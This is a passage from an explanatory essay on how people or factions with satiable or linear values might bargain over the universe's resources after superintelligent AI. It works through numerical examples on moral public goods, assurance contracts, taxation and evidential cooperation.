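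In one of the paper's examples, giving everyone alive an income of $40,000 a year would take 5 per cent of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. An online summary of the paper, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, says 0.00001 per cent might one day be enough. By the same arithmetic, the economy would have to double about 25 times for that share to provide the same income.

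Bostrom and colleagues argue that it may not matter much whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of its income to people elsewhere, as long as it gives something. They conclude that, with such abundance, reducing the chance of giving nothing is more important than raising the average amount. The table applies this idea to galaxies by comparing a guaranteed 0.1 per cent of the stock with a coin toss for 20 per cent or nothing, which averages 10 per cent.

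| Kind of value | Guaranteed 0.1% | Coin toss for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 10% |
| Square root | 3.2% | 22% |
| Logarithm, unit one star system | 86% | 48% |
| Saturating, k = 10¹¹ | nearly 100% | 50% |

The guarantee is much better than the coin toss for the logarithmic and saturating factions. The square-root faction should take the coin toss, even though its value is also concave.

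Bostrom and colleagues offer several reasons for epsilon-magnanimity. Many people and groups alive today would prefer a future shaped by it. It is also prudent for anyone unsure which values are right, and it is an easy way to fulfil a duty to be generous.

They make a related argument for sharing the gains from AI. Nobody yet knows who will create superintelligence, and most people have diminishing returns to wealth and power, so they should want insurance. Suppose ten factions each have a 10 per cent chance of getting everything, and they agree in advance that the winner will give each of the others 0.1 per cent. A faction with the saturating curve then gets nearly 100 per cent of what it wants on average, up from 10 per cent without the agreement. A linear faction has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 99.1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of receiving 0.1 per cent, so its average is still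 exactly 10 per cent.

Linear factions therefore lose nothing on average by agreeing beforehand. But a linear faction that agreed only after winning would give up 0.9 per cent of the universe and get nothing back, so the agreement has to be binding before anyone knows who the winner is.

Forethought also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views, because this could achieve a near-best future by the standards of many of them while taking very little from other views. MacAskill adds that the importance of doing so depends on how we compare bounded and unbounded views. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a satiable view and a linear one, but treats the best future on the linear view as a billion times as important. Reserving 0.1 per cent of resources for the satiable view would then lose about a million times as much value on the linear view as it gained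 on the satiable one. Reserving a single galaxy would lose only about a twentieth as much as it gained. Even someone who gives linear value this much weight should therefore guarantee the satiable view some resources, but far less than 0.1 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues limit their proposal to satiable values that people have little reason to oppose, apart from the resources needed to satisfy them. These include basic incomes, help for wild animals, and many artistic and community projects. The proposal excludes the claims of both sides in the Temple Mount dispute and the wish to have every distant star left alone.

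It also excludes linear values. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans live well on a tiny share of the resources. That future could satisfy epsilon-magnanimity and still give a total utilitarian almost nothing.

The guarantee also doesn't determine who gets the rest. In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians receive nearly every galaxy in return for leaving one alone. A satiable faction that receives its share as a gift has no other galaxies to hand over. The utilitarians would have to get them from whoever controls them, which may be another linear faction with very different plans.

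## What can linear views gain by dealing with one another?

Suppose two factions with linear value each own half the stock, and neither cares about place, time or risk. Neither gains from swapping galaxies, because each values every galaxy equally. But they can still gain by building a hybrid good, which is a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more value systems. If they can find one, both may do better by using the whole stock for it than by building their own favourites on separate halves.

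### Hybrid goods

Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create one society whose members are very blissful and very wise. If it produced 90 per cent of the bliss and 90 per cent of the wisdom possible per star, each faction's value fraction would rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

Two equal linear factions can at most double their value this way, since each starts with half of what it could get from controlling everything. By the same reasoning, n equal factions can at most multiply theirs by n. To come close to that limit, they need a single use of resources that is nearly ideal by all n standards. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) doubts that such a use would usually exist for a hundred value systems.

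A hybrid can be worth building even if it falls far short of each faction's ideal. Suppose n factions own equal shares of the stock, and the hybrid gives each of them a fraction h of the value of its ideal. Converting the whole stock multiplies each faction's value by nh, so every faction gains if h is above 1/n. With a hundred factions, a hybrid that each thought half as good as its own favourite would multiply each faction's value by fifty. Factions with larger shares have less to gain. One that already owns 90 per cent of the stock can gain at most a ninth, and it would refuse to convert everything into a hybrid worth less than 90 per cent of its ideal.

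Whether a good enough hybrid exists depends on how much of one ideal people must give up to get more of the other. Let b be the bliss in a galaxy and w the wisdom, each as a fraction of the most the galaxy could hold. If b² + w² = 1, a balanced galaxy scores 71 per cent on both, and two equal factions should build only balanced galaxies. If b + w = 1, it scores 50 per cent on both, so the factions do no better than by dividing the galaxies equally. If √b + √w = 1, it scores only 25 per cent on both, and each faction should pursue its own ideal in its own half.

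Forethought thinks that linear views will rarely gain much from hybrids. People with such views want the most value per unit of resources, which may require a very specific arrangement. A mind designed only for pleasure might not need wisdom, and adding some could greatly reduce its pleasure.

Factions with similar views may gain the least. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob both think nobody can worship two gods at once, so no hybrid would satisfy them both. Either of them could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, perhaps by putting temples in a protected forest.

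This assumes that Annie sees no value in worship of Bob's god. If she thought it half as good as worship of her own, she would start with 75 per cent of what she wanted, 50 from her own half of the universe and 25 from Bob's. Because she would start with more, she would have less to gain from trade.

### Goods that many people value a little

Factions that most want very different things might still share a weaker preference for a moral public good, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. An end to extreme poverty is one example. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise.

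The term comes from Paul Christiano's online essay *Moral public goods* (2020), which describes a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. The nobles would all like everyone to give to the peasants, but no noble thinks it worthwhile to give alone. Suppose each noble has 10,000 times a peasant's income, welfare is logarithmic in income, and each noble cares as much about the peasants' average welfare as about their own. A noble who gives away an amount equal to one peasant's income, split evenly among the peasants, loses 1/10,000 of a unit of welfare and raises the peasants' average by only 1/1,000,000. If all the nobles do the same, each still loses 1/10,000, but the average rises by 1/1,000. With these numbers, every noble would like all of them to give away 45 per cent of their incomes.

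Forethought applies the idea to distant galaxies that their owners will never visit. In its example, a million people each own one galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves, an idiosyncratic good that nobody else values, or with a shared good that they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person's value is linear in both goods, but they value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good.

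A million people with one galaxy each would, acting separately, fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves. If they all agree to fund a shared good instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

In general, let N people own equal amounts of resources, and let m be the value of the shared good relative to a person's own good. Someone who spends one unit on their own good gets 1. If everyone spends one unit on the shared good, each person gets mN. They should all agree to switch if mN is at least 1, which means

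N ≥ 1/m.

The calculation is the same as for hybrid goods, with m in place of h. A moral public good is, in effect, a hybrid that most people consider very poor, but so many people value it a little that it is still better than everyone acting alone. Forethought treats the two separately because a shared good is easier to find, since nobody has to design something nearly ideal by a million different standards.

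The thousandfold gain still leaves each person with a small value fraction. Someone who controlled all million galaxies and filled them with simulations of themselves would get a million units of value, while the agreement gives each person a thousand. Each person's value fraction rises from a millionth to only a thousandth. Anyone with more than a one in a thousand chance of seizing everything would prefer to gamble, if losing meant getting nothing and the fight wasted nothing. But if we count only the moral part of people's values, the agreement produces the best possible future, because every galaxy goes to the shared good.

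### Ten billion people and 100 trillion dollars

Forethought adds ordinary comforts to the example, in a model where person i has the utility function

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here xᵢ is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. The table shows what they buy.

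| Who decides | Basics | Own simulations | Shared good | Utility of each person who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Everyone, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Everyone, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to a person's utility, where x is the amount already spent on basics, and an extra dollar of simulations always adds 0.025. The two are equal when x is $400, so the ruler buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations. A dollar of the shared good adds only five trillionths, so the ruler never buys any.

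When 10 billion people each have $10,000 and act separately, they make the same choice. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations.

If they act together, each dollar a person gives is matched by a dollar from each of the others, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good. That adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to the person's utility, twice what a dollar of simulations adds. Each person now spends only $100 on basics, the point at which another dollar of basics also adds 0.05, and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good.

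Almost all the money therefore moves to the shared good, but each person's utility does not quite double, because people in the model value simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good and there are only 10 billion people to share the cost. If there were 4.9 billion people, they would spend nothing on the shared good, even with perfect coordination. If there were 5.1 billion, they would spend 98 per cent of their wealth on it, although each would gain only about 2 per cent in utility.

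Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. If so, a population of billions that could coordinate would put nearly everything into the shared good, whether people were very selfish or only fairly selfish. How selfish they are may therefore matter little compared with which good they share.

### The temptation to let others pay

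Everyone in the million-galaxy example wants the agreement to succeed, but each person would do slightly better if it succeeded without them. The table shows the value one person gets, depending on what they and the others do.

| This person's galaxy goes to | If nobody else funds the shared good | If everybody else funds it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own simulations | 1 | about 1,001 |
| The shared good | 0.001 | 1,000 |

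Keeping the galaxy adds about 1, whatever the others do. If everyone keeps their galaxy for this reason, everyone ends up with 1 instead of 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players instead of two.

The owners of some public goods can charge for them. Lighthouses, for example, may once have relied on harbour fees, since a ship that stayed out of the harbour benefited less from the light. A moral public good doesn't allow even this partial exclusion. Someone who simply wants happy civilisations to exist gets what they want as soon as other people create them.

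Social pressure can help in small groups, but Forethought thinks it works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. A community of a thousand can support a shared good only if its members value that good at least a thousandth as much as their own goods. Communities may also enforce arbitrary norms, or punish people too harshly for breaking them.

### Why contracts fail in large groups

Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts, because superintelligent AI could make promises credible and negotiation easy. An obvious candidate is the assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others also sign.

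If the contract requires everybody's signature, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But in a large group, at least one refusal is very likely. Even if each of a million people were 99.999 per cent certain to sign, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

A lower threshold makes the contract more robust but brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought models a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent of people sign, in which case each signatory pays $1. People decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. Signing benefits the signer only if that signature is the one that reaches the threshold. If enough others sign anyway, the signer pays $1 for a contract that would have taken effect without them.

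Suppose everyone signs with the same probability. In equilibrium, that probability makes each person indifferent between signing and not signing, so

P(exactly one more signature is needed) × (B − 1) = P(the others are enough),

where B is the value to each person of the contract taking effect. The table gives the chance of success in four cases.

| Number of people | Value of the shared good (own good = 1) | Benefit to each person if the contract succeeds | Chance of success |
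|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $900 | 81% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | 0.1% |

Forethought gives 0.001 per cent for the last case, but its own condition implies about 0.1 per cent. The contract almost always fails with either figure, even though everyone could pay $1 and get $900.

With a million people, the same $900 is enough to make the contract succeed four times out of five. Group size matters because it changes the chance that one signature is decisive, which is at most about 1 in 750 in a group of a million and 1 in 7,500 in a group of 100 million. In the larger group, a $900 benefit is therefore worth at most 12 cents to someone deciding whether to sign, so they will risk $1 for it only if they expect the contract to fail anyway.

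If government or perfect coordination can make everyone pay, N must be at least 1/m. For this contract to have even odds of success, N must be about 0.17/m². If people value the shared good at a thousandth of their own, they need 1,000 people in the first case and about 175,000 under the contract. At a hundred-thousandth, they need 100,000 and about 1.7 billion.

These results assume that everybody behaves alike. There are other equilibria in which exactly 90 per cent of people sign and every signature is decisive. But the group then needs some way to choose the tenth who don't have to contribute, and everyone would like to be among them.

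Other contracts have similar problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if the deal falls through, but people can still hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding matches private donations from a central pot, which somebody has to fill. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-round scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that nobody can be kept from enjoying. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has not studied them as closely.

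### Changing one's own values

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing who will sign. AI systems, or people with AI advisers, might be able to prove what they value and how they will decide. A mediator could then offer a unanimous contract to exactly those who would accept it.

But this gives people a reason to change what they value before the mediator arrives. Suppose one of the million owners alters her mind so that she no longer cares about the shared good. She will certainly refuse to contribute, so the mediator leaves her out and the others go ahead without her. By her original standards, she gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000. If everyone does the same, nobody wants the shared good any more, and each person gets 1 by their original standards.

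The mediator could announce in advance that the contract will include everyone who ever cared about the good, and will fail if any of them refuses. Nobody would then gain by changing their values, provided the mediator could check their histories. But if someone changed their values before the announcement, the mediator would have to either drop them or abandon the deal, so both sides have a reason to commit first. Forethought thinks this problem may have no solution.

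The problem seems less serious when the gain from free-riding is small. In this example, the owner would risk destroying a deal worth 1,000 to gain 1, and would have to give up something she cares about to do so. She should take the risk only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the mediator will go ahead without her. Free-riding is a greater danger in a model like the one with 10 billion people, where the deal is worth less than twice as much as having no deal.

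### The case for taxation

Governments don't need to collect signatures, because they can make people pay. Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best way to fund moral public goods, and that these goods would get the most funding if power were widely spread and a government could tax everyone for the goods voters chose.

*Moral public goods* makes a similar argument against the economist David Friedman's libertarian view that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes can. If everyone prefers a world in which everyone pays, taxes can give them all something they want that voluntary giving would not provide.

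The argument is weaker when some people do not want the good. Suppose 600,000 of the million galaxy owners value it and the other 400,000 don't. If the majority votes to tax everyone's whole galaxy, its members each get 1,000 and the minority gets nothing. If the government taxed only those who value the good, each of them would still get 600 and the others would keep their galaxies. That seems much fairer, but it gives everyone a reason to say they don't care about the good, or to stop caring. Christiano accepts that the most selfish people may lose a little from taxation, but in these linear examples they lose nearly everything, because the tax takes nearly everything.

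Separate governments face the same temptation as separate people. Christiano imagines people in rich countries who care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. Their governments might each spend 10 per cent of their redistribution abroad, although all the voters would prefer a treaty committing every country to 50 per cent.

This is why Forethought warns against millions of independent territories that cannot make one another contribute. If distant star systems are as easy to defend as Forethought thinks, nobody could later collect taxes there by force, so the owners would have to make a binding commitment to contribute before they left.

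### Where the result fails

All this depends on people responding to the price of the shared good. When 10 billion people act together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion of the good, and people in the model respond by giving almost everything. Real donors seldom give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is much more effective than they thought.

In a simple model, such people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on private and moral goods. Someone who gives 10 per cent will go on giving 10 per cent however much good it does, so neither coordination nor a wider spread of wealth changes the total given. Forethought shows that fixed fractions can result if a person's selfish and moral sides bargain under the Nash rule and have the same kind of diminishing returns. If the selfish side has logarithmic value and the moral side linear value, the moral share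 instead grows with wealth. Under the function g × log(1 + x), the moral share is about 88 per cent of 10,000 units of wealth and 98 per cent of 10²² units.

In the bargain with fixed fractions, the moral side cares about what this person gives, not about the total that everyone gives. One commenter on *Moral public goods* suspects that charity today is largely like this. The commenter says that people coordinate across borders far less on foreign aid than on pollution and arms control, and takes this as a sign that donors mainly want to see themselves as good people. The commenter later conceded overlooking the World Bank and an international target for aid. But if the suspicion is even partly right, people may care much less about distant happy civilisations than about having helped to create some.

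Spreading resources more widely can also reduce spending on the shared good if people do not coordinate. Suppose each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is their spending on private goods and g is total spending on the shared good. A single ruler would spend about 1 per cent of the stock on the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares would together spend about 0.01 per cent if they acted separately, and 50 per cent if they acted together. The ruler spends more on the shared good than the hundred acting separately because one person's private wants become less pressing when that person holds all the wealth, whereas the hundred must meet a hundred people's wants from the same stock.

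If people want only a limited amount for private use, one ruler may even devote more to the shared good than many people who coordinate perfectly. Suppose each of 8 billion people wants only one galaxy for private use, but would fill that galaxy before giving anything to the shared good, even if everyone else contributed too. Private use then takes up 40 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies, and the other 60 per cent goes to the shared good. A ruler with the same values would keep one galaxy and devote the rest to the shared good. If each person wanted only one star system, private use would take up less than a trillionth of the total, and the difference would hardly matter.

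For a deal to help, people also need to have some values in common and some that differ. People who want exactly the same thing will fund it without a deal, and people with nothing in common have nothing to fund together. Any group with a shared goal can make its own agreement, but that goal may not be the one with the widest appeal. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values each unit devoted to their own simulations at 1, to their nation at 0.01, and to the good that everyone shares at 0.0001. If each of the nation's billion people contributes a unit to the nation, the nationalist values the total at 10 million. If each of the world's 10 billion people contributes a unit to the shared good, the nationalist values the total at only 1 million, so they should join the national deal. If every nation is the same size and its people think alike, national projects fill the universe.

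Even a good that everybody shares may be worth little. For example, people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively or to keep enormous regions empty. Forethought would prefer personal consumption to either, but doubts that such cases will dominate, since most people's values are not directly opposed. A less obvious danger is that humans may place special value on minds like their own, and fund galaxies of happy humans when other minds could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources.

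If there are moral facts, many people may give some weight to whatever is really best, which would make it a natural choice for a shared good. Even a very small weight would be enough in a large population. But people would have to agree on what is best. If each funded a slightly different version of flourishing, and a slight difference destroyed most of the value, then m would be tiny and they would again have to look for hybrids.

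### Cooperating with agents nobody can meet

Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to fund shared goods without taxes or contracts. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of yourself in another room, your choice cannot affect the copy's, but the reasoning that leads you to cooperate would probably lead the copy to cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, you should ignore this correlation, because only the effects of your choice matter. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news, and cooperating is good news because it is evidence that the copy will cooperate.

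Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), combined this reasoning with the idea that the universe is probably very large. If so, there may be huge numbers of civilisations we can never contact, and some of their members may make decisions much as we do. Someone who cares about what happens there has a reason to take the inhabitants' values into account, since doing so is evidence that the inhabitants will do likewise.

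Treutlein models compromise as a game among many players in separate universes. Each player has a type, which specifies their values and what they can do to further their own and others' values. A player of type t assigns probability p(t′|t) to any other player being of type t′. When there are very many players, what a player does in their own universe contributes almost nothing to the total they care about. Type t then gains from a compromise if the total benefit it receives from other types' compromising, with each type's contribution weighted by p(t′|t), is at least as large as its loss from players of type t compromising, weighted by p(t|t).

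We can apply this to the choice between private and shared goods. Suppose players value the private good of anyone of their own type at 1, the private goods of other types at nothing, and the shared good at m. Write p for p(t|t). Each player of another type who switches to the shared good adds m, and each player of the same type who switches takes away 1 − m. Everyone should switch if

(1 − p)m ≥ p(1 − m),

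which simplifies to m ≥ p. If there are a million equally common types, p is one millionth, and a shared good worth a thousandth as much as the private one again brings a thousandfold gain. The condition is the same as N ≥ 1/m, with the number of types in place of the number of people.

This kind of cooperation would remove the temptation to free-ride, because a player who kept their resources would learn that similar players elsewhere were probably keeping theirs. It would also work for a single ruler, who spent nothing on the shared good in the earlier model. If people value only their own consumption, almost nobody else shares their private values. Forethought suggests that each dollar they moved to the shared good might then correspond to more than $10³⁰ of it across all universes.

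That enormous figure rests on several disputed assumptions, the most basic of which concerns decision theory. Many academic philosophers support causal decision theory, but *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an online defence of ECL, argues that the theory gives bad advice in some cases. In one, Bob has written down that the past state of the world would cause you to take the second of two bets. The first bet pays more whether or not he is right, so a causal theorist arguably has to take it. But anyone who takes it should be confident that Bob is wrong, and so expect to lose a dollar instead of winning one. A commenter finds cases like this too contrived or underspecified to count against a theory. People who are unsure which theory is right might still cooperate because so much more is at stake if the evidential theory is right, but the FAQ accepts that this is a bad reason for someone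 who thinks that theory almost certainly false.

The correlations may also be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of others. Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely shared values and correlated decisions go together. In the example with a million types, suppose a player's choice is perfectly correlated with the choices of their own type. Moving to the shared good is then worthwhile only if the correlation with other types is at least about 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the player ends up with about ten times as much value. At 0.01 per cent, they lose about nine-tenths of the value they would otherwise have had. Nobody can measure these correlations, since the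 other agents are out of reach.

It may also be unclear whom to help. Alice's choice might be evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. The FAQ tentatively concludes that Alice should benefit Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers. If everyone follows this rule, Bob benefits Alice, and her choice is evidence that he will. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a policy that all the agents could follow when their influence on one another is unequal. Distant superintelligences might already know so much about us that they would learn nothing from our choices.

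Agents willing to cooperate would still have to arrive at the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might be an obvious choice, though it is sometimes unstable. The FAQ expresses the hope that very different agents could all make the same general commitment, to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. It also mentions an unpublished argument that agents' options differ too much for any of this to matter in practice.

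Treutlein's model assumes a finite number of agents, although an infinite universe is the kind most likely to contain enough of them. In an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of you, a gain of $1 for each copy and a gain of $2 for each copy both add up to infinity, so neither choice is better unless there is some other way to compare them. Most of Treutlein's results also assume that each universe adds value independently of the others. That is true for a total utilitarian, but not for someone who cares about average wellbeing across all universes, or who values additional good less the more good exists everywhere.

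Not everyone who takes the idea seriously expects enormous gains. According to the FAQ, Oesterheld estimates that acting on the idea is about as valuable as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5.

Cooperation of this kind could also change which goods people fund. A tax on Earth's descendants would pay for goods that humans and their AI systems both value. If humans also took account of alien minds with very different bodies and histories, they might choose something with much wider appeal, which Forethought thinks is more likely to be really best. But the interests that cooperating civilisations share might also be narrower, such as survival, growth and knowledge, and these may not be valuable in themselves.

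## Would the bargainers' values be linear or concave when the division happens?

Few people today want a billion galaxies for anything. But the people who divide the universe may be millions or billions of times richer than people are now, and people spend on different wants as they get richer. Claims to territory may also change hands before anyone settles it. If they do, most galaxies could end up used for linear values even if most people's values are satiable.

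### What a very rich person buys next

Suppose someone's utility is

u = √x + ay,

where x is their spending on a satiable want such as comfort, y is their spending on a linear want, and a is a constant. As with the basics and simulations in the previous section, this person spends on comfort only until another dollar of it adds no more than a, which happens at x = 1/(4a²). Every dollar beyond that goes to the linear want. If a is 0.001, the switch comes at $250,000.

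| Total wealth | Spent on comfort | Spent on the linear want | Value of having a tenth of this wealth, compared with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| $1 million | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 0.025% | 99.975% | 10% |

The last column shows the same person turning from a square-root bargainer into a linear one. Weakening the linear want only delays the switch: if a is a thousand times smaller, it comes at $250 billion, more than almost anyone has today. But someone who now has $100,000 and becomes a billion times richer would still spend 99.75 per cent of their fortune on the linear want.

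Forethought considers this a good argument that most of the resources people deliberately allocate will go to linear wants. The argument doesn't apply to people who have no linear wants, or to those who divide their budget in fixed proportions however rich they are.

A person can also devote almost everything to a linear want without being insatiable. Suppose someone has the saturating curve with k = 10¹¹ star systems, plus a linear want so weak that devoting the whole universe to it would add only a hundredth as much value as comfort does. Given the whole universe, this person would keep about six galaxies for comfort and devote 20 billion to the linear want. Yet the six galaxies alone would provide 99 per cent of the value they would get from the whole universe, so they should prefer six for certain to a 98 per cent chance of getting everything. They would bargain like a linear faction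 only once those six were secure, which is one reason the timing of a deal matters so much.

### Copies, monuments and rank

If the linear want is a wish to do good, the very rich will give away nearly everything. But selfish wants can be linear too, like the wish for simulations of oneself in the previous section. Forethought also gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies as people collect stamps, or to have ever more shrines to themselves. A linear want can also be moral but mistaken, like that of the temple-builders described earlier.

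The wish to be richer than as many people as possible is concave for each person, because fewer people are left to overtake as their wealth grows, and none once they are the richest. But as Forethought points out, if many people want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit. Each has a reason to outbid the others, and no number of galaxies can satisfy them all.

Suppose two rivals own a thousand galaxies each and care only about outranking each other. Neither loses anything if both give up 999, so they could agree to sell the surplus to someone who wants it, provided each could check that the other was selling too.

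Moorhouse and MacAskill look at billionaires for evidence on whether wealth makes people more altruistic. In their essay for Forethought, they put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill estimates the giving figure from the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022 and billionaires' share of that group's wealth, which is about a quarter.

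This is weak evidence against a shift to altruism. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, and they may give some of their savings to charity later. The figures are also not evidence against a shift to linear wants in general, since someone who keeps accumulating long after meeting every material need may have a linear want for wealth or power.

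### Who ends up with the galaxies

Even if nobody's values change, people with linear values could come to own a larger share of the wealth. People who care as much about the distant future as about today have more reason to save. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth that earns 5 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends four-fifths of its return, the first will own 60 per cent of their combined wealth after ten years and 98 per cent after a century. An early division would therefore leave little time for this kind of selection.

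Willingness to take risks has a similar effect. Suppose the members of two equally rich groups can repeatedly make bets that either triple the stake or lose it, with even odds. People with linear value stake everything each time, while people with square-root value stake half their wealth. After five rounds, about 97 per cent of the linear group have nothing, but the rest have enough to bring the group's wealth to 7.6 times its original level on average. The square-root group has about 3.1 times its original wealth, so the linear group owns roughly 71 per cent of the total.

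This works only if different people's bets succeed or fail independently. If the whole linear group bets on the same event each round, it has a 31 in 32 chance of losing everything within five rounds, in which case the cautious group is left with the universe. Bettors can largely avoid this risk when betting on whether aliens have already settled a particular galaxy, because they can spread their claims over many galaxies, but they can't avoid it when betting on whether intergalactic travel is possible at all, because those bets all depend on the same fact.

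Trade could move territory much faster than saving. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models an auction of space in which most bidders are "easygoers", whose values have diminishing returns. They bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, leaving the cheap, distant galaxies to the few bidders with linear values. If the easygoers have 98 per cent of the money but want only the nearest thousand galaxies, the linear bidders can buy all but one 20-millionth of the galaxies with the other 2 per cent. Forethought also expects easygoers to trade away most of their resources because they dislike risk, and so prefer safe claims near Earth to distant ones that aliens may already occupy.

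As in the Milky Way trade, the sellers may lose nothing by their own standards, because their value fraction can rise while their share of the stock falls. Individual gamblers with linear values are the most likely to end up with nothing, although each thought the gamble worth taking. A sale could still hurt the sellers if territory brings military or political power, because the buyers might later use that power to take what the sellers kept.

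This process does not select for good values. A patient investor may be saving for a billion years of private pleasure, and Forethought adds that discounting the future might even be morally right.

### Concave values that act like linear ones

Some people with concave values would bargain as if their values were linear. This can happen with a bounded view that counts good everywhere, because humanity can change the total only slightly.

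Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for several moral views that don't simply add up the value of each life. The simplest is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose there is a background population that will exist whatever we do, with average welfare c. If it is large enough, creating new people changes the overall average roughly in proportion to

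(their average welfare − c) × (their number).

For a fixed average welfare above c, twice as many new people are then about twice as good.

In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, 10 billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however large n is, because the second always leaves the average below 1.5. Now let n be a trillion and add a background population whose average welfare is 0. By their formula, creating the trillion people is better if the background population exceeds about 3.4 billion.

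In a division of the universe, though, an average utilitarian's values are close to linear only if the background population is large compared with everyone the stock could support. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that settling the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. Suppose that 10 quintillion animals have lived on Earth at any one time for 500 million years, and that new ones replaced them every year. That makes only 5 × 10²⁷ animals. If their average welfare was 0 and all the new lives are equally good, an average utilitarian with 1 per cent of the stock would get 99.5 per cent of the value of having it all. With a background as large as the whole potential population, the figure falls to 2 per cent, and with a background a hundred times that size it is almost exactly 1 per cent. An average utilitarian would therefore bargain like a linear faction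 only if the background included a great many aliens, or something like them.

A large background population does not make every view additive. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism gives less weight to people the higher they rank in welfare. Tarsney and Thomas show that, when the background population is large and varied, this view tends to rank a tiny benefit to someone worse off above an enormous benefit to someone slightly better off.

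A view can avoid this dependence on the background by counting only the difference that humanity makes. MacAskill argues that such views are seriously flawed because they can rank one gamble above another that gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value in the universe. But someone who just wants a comfortable life isn't assessing the universe, and aliens' comfort doesn't make their own worth any less to them.

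Concave value can also become linear when a faction creates more people. Suppose a person with r units of resources has wellbeing √r − 1, so that a life with less than one unit is not worth living. Each person benefits less from each extra unit. But a faction that wants as much total wellbeing as possible does best by creating one person for every 4 units it controls, each with a wellbeing of 1. Its total value is then a quarter of its resources, so doubling its resources doubles that value. This makes the faction's values linear only if its members think it good to create extra happy people. If they care only about people who already exist, they can still run out of uses for new galaxies.

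### Why satiable values might last

Superintelligent advisers might persuade more people to adopt linear views. For example, they could point out that it seems odd for the value of helping someone today to depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt or live in a distant galaxy. Forethought notes that, among views in population ethics that satisfy some standard axioms, only those linear in population size avoid this dependence.

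People may not want to follow such arguments wherever they lead. In Forethought's example, you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would no longer think their interests deserved special weight. You would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it not to change their minds, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. Even a patient explanation might not persuade them, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

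People can also protect their present values on purpose. They may choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. Forethought suggests they could also commit resources irrevocably to a purpose, or arrange never to hear arguments that might change their minds. A community that wanted to remain content with one planet could use the same methods.

Views about personal identity limit some of the selfish linear wants. A person who doesn't regard a copy as themselves gets no selfish benefit from a million copies. Someone who wants to remain recognisably human may also refuse changes that would let them enjoy a galaxy's worth of computation. Others will feel differently, and Forethought lists technology that lets individuals benefit from vast resources as one reason future people might want more.

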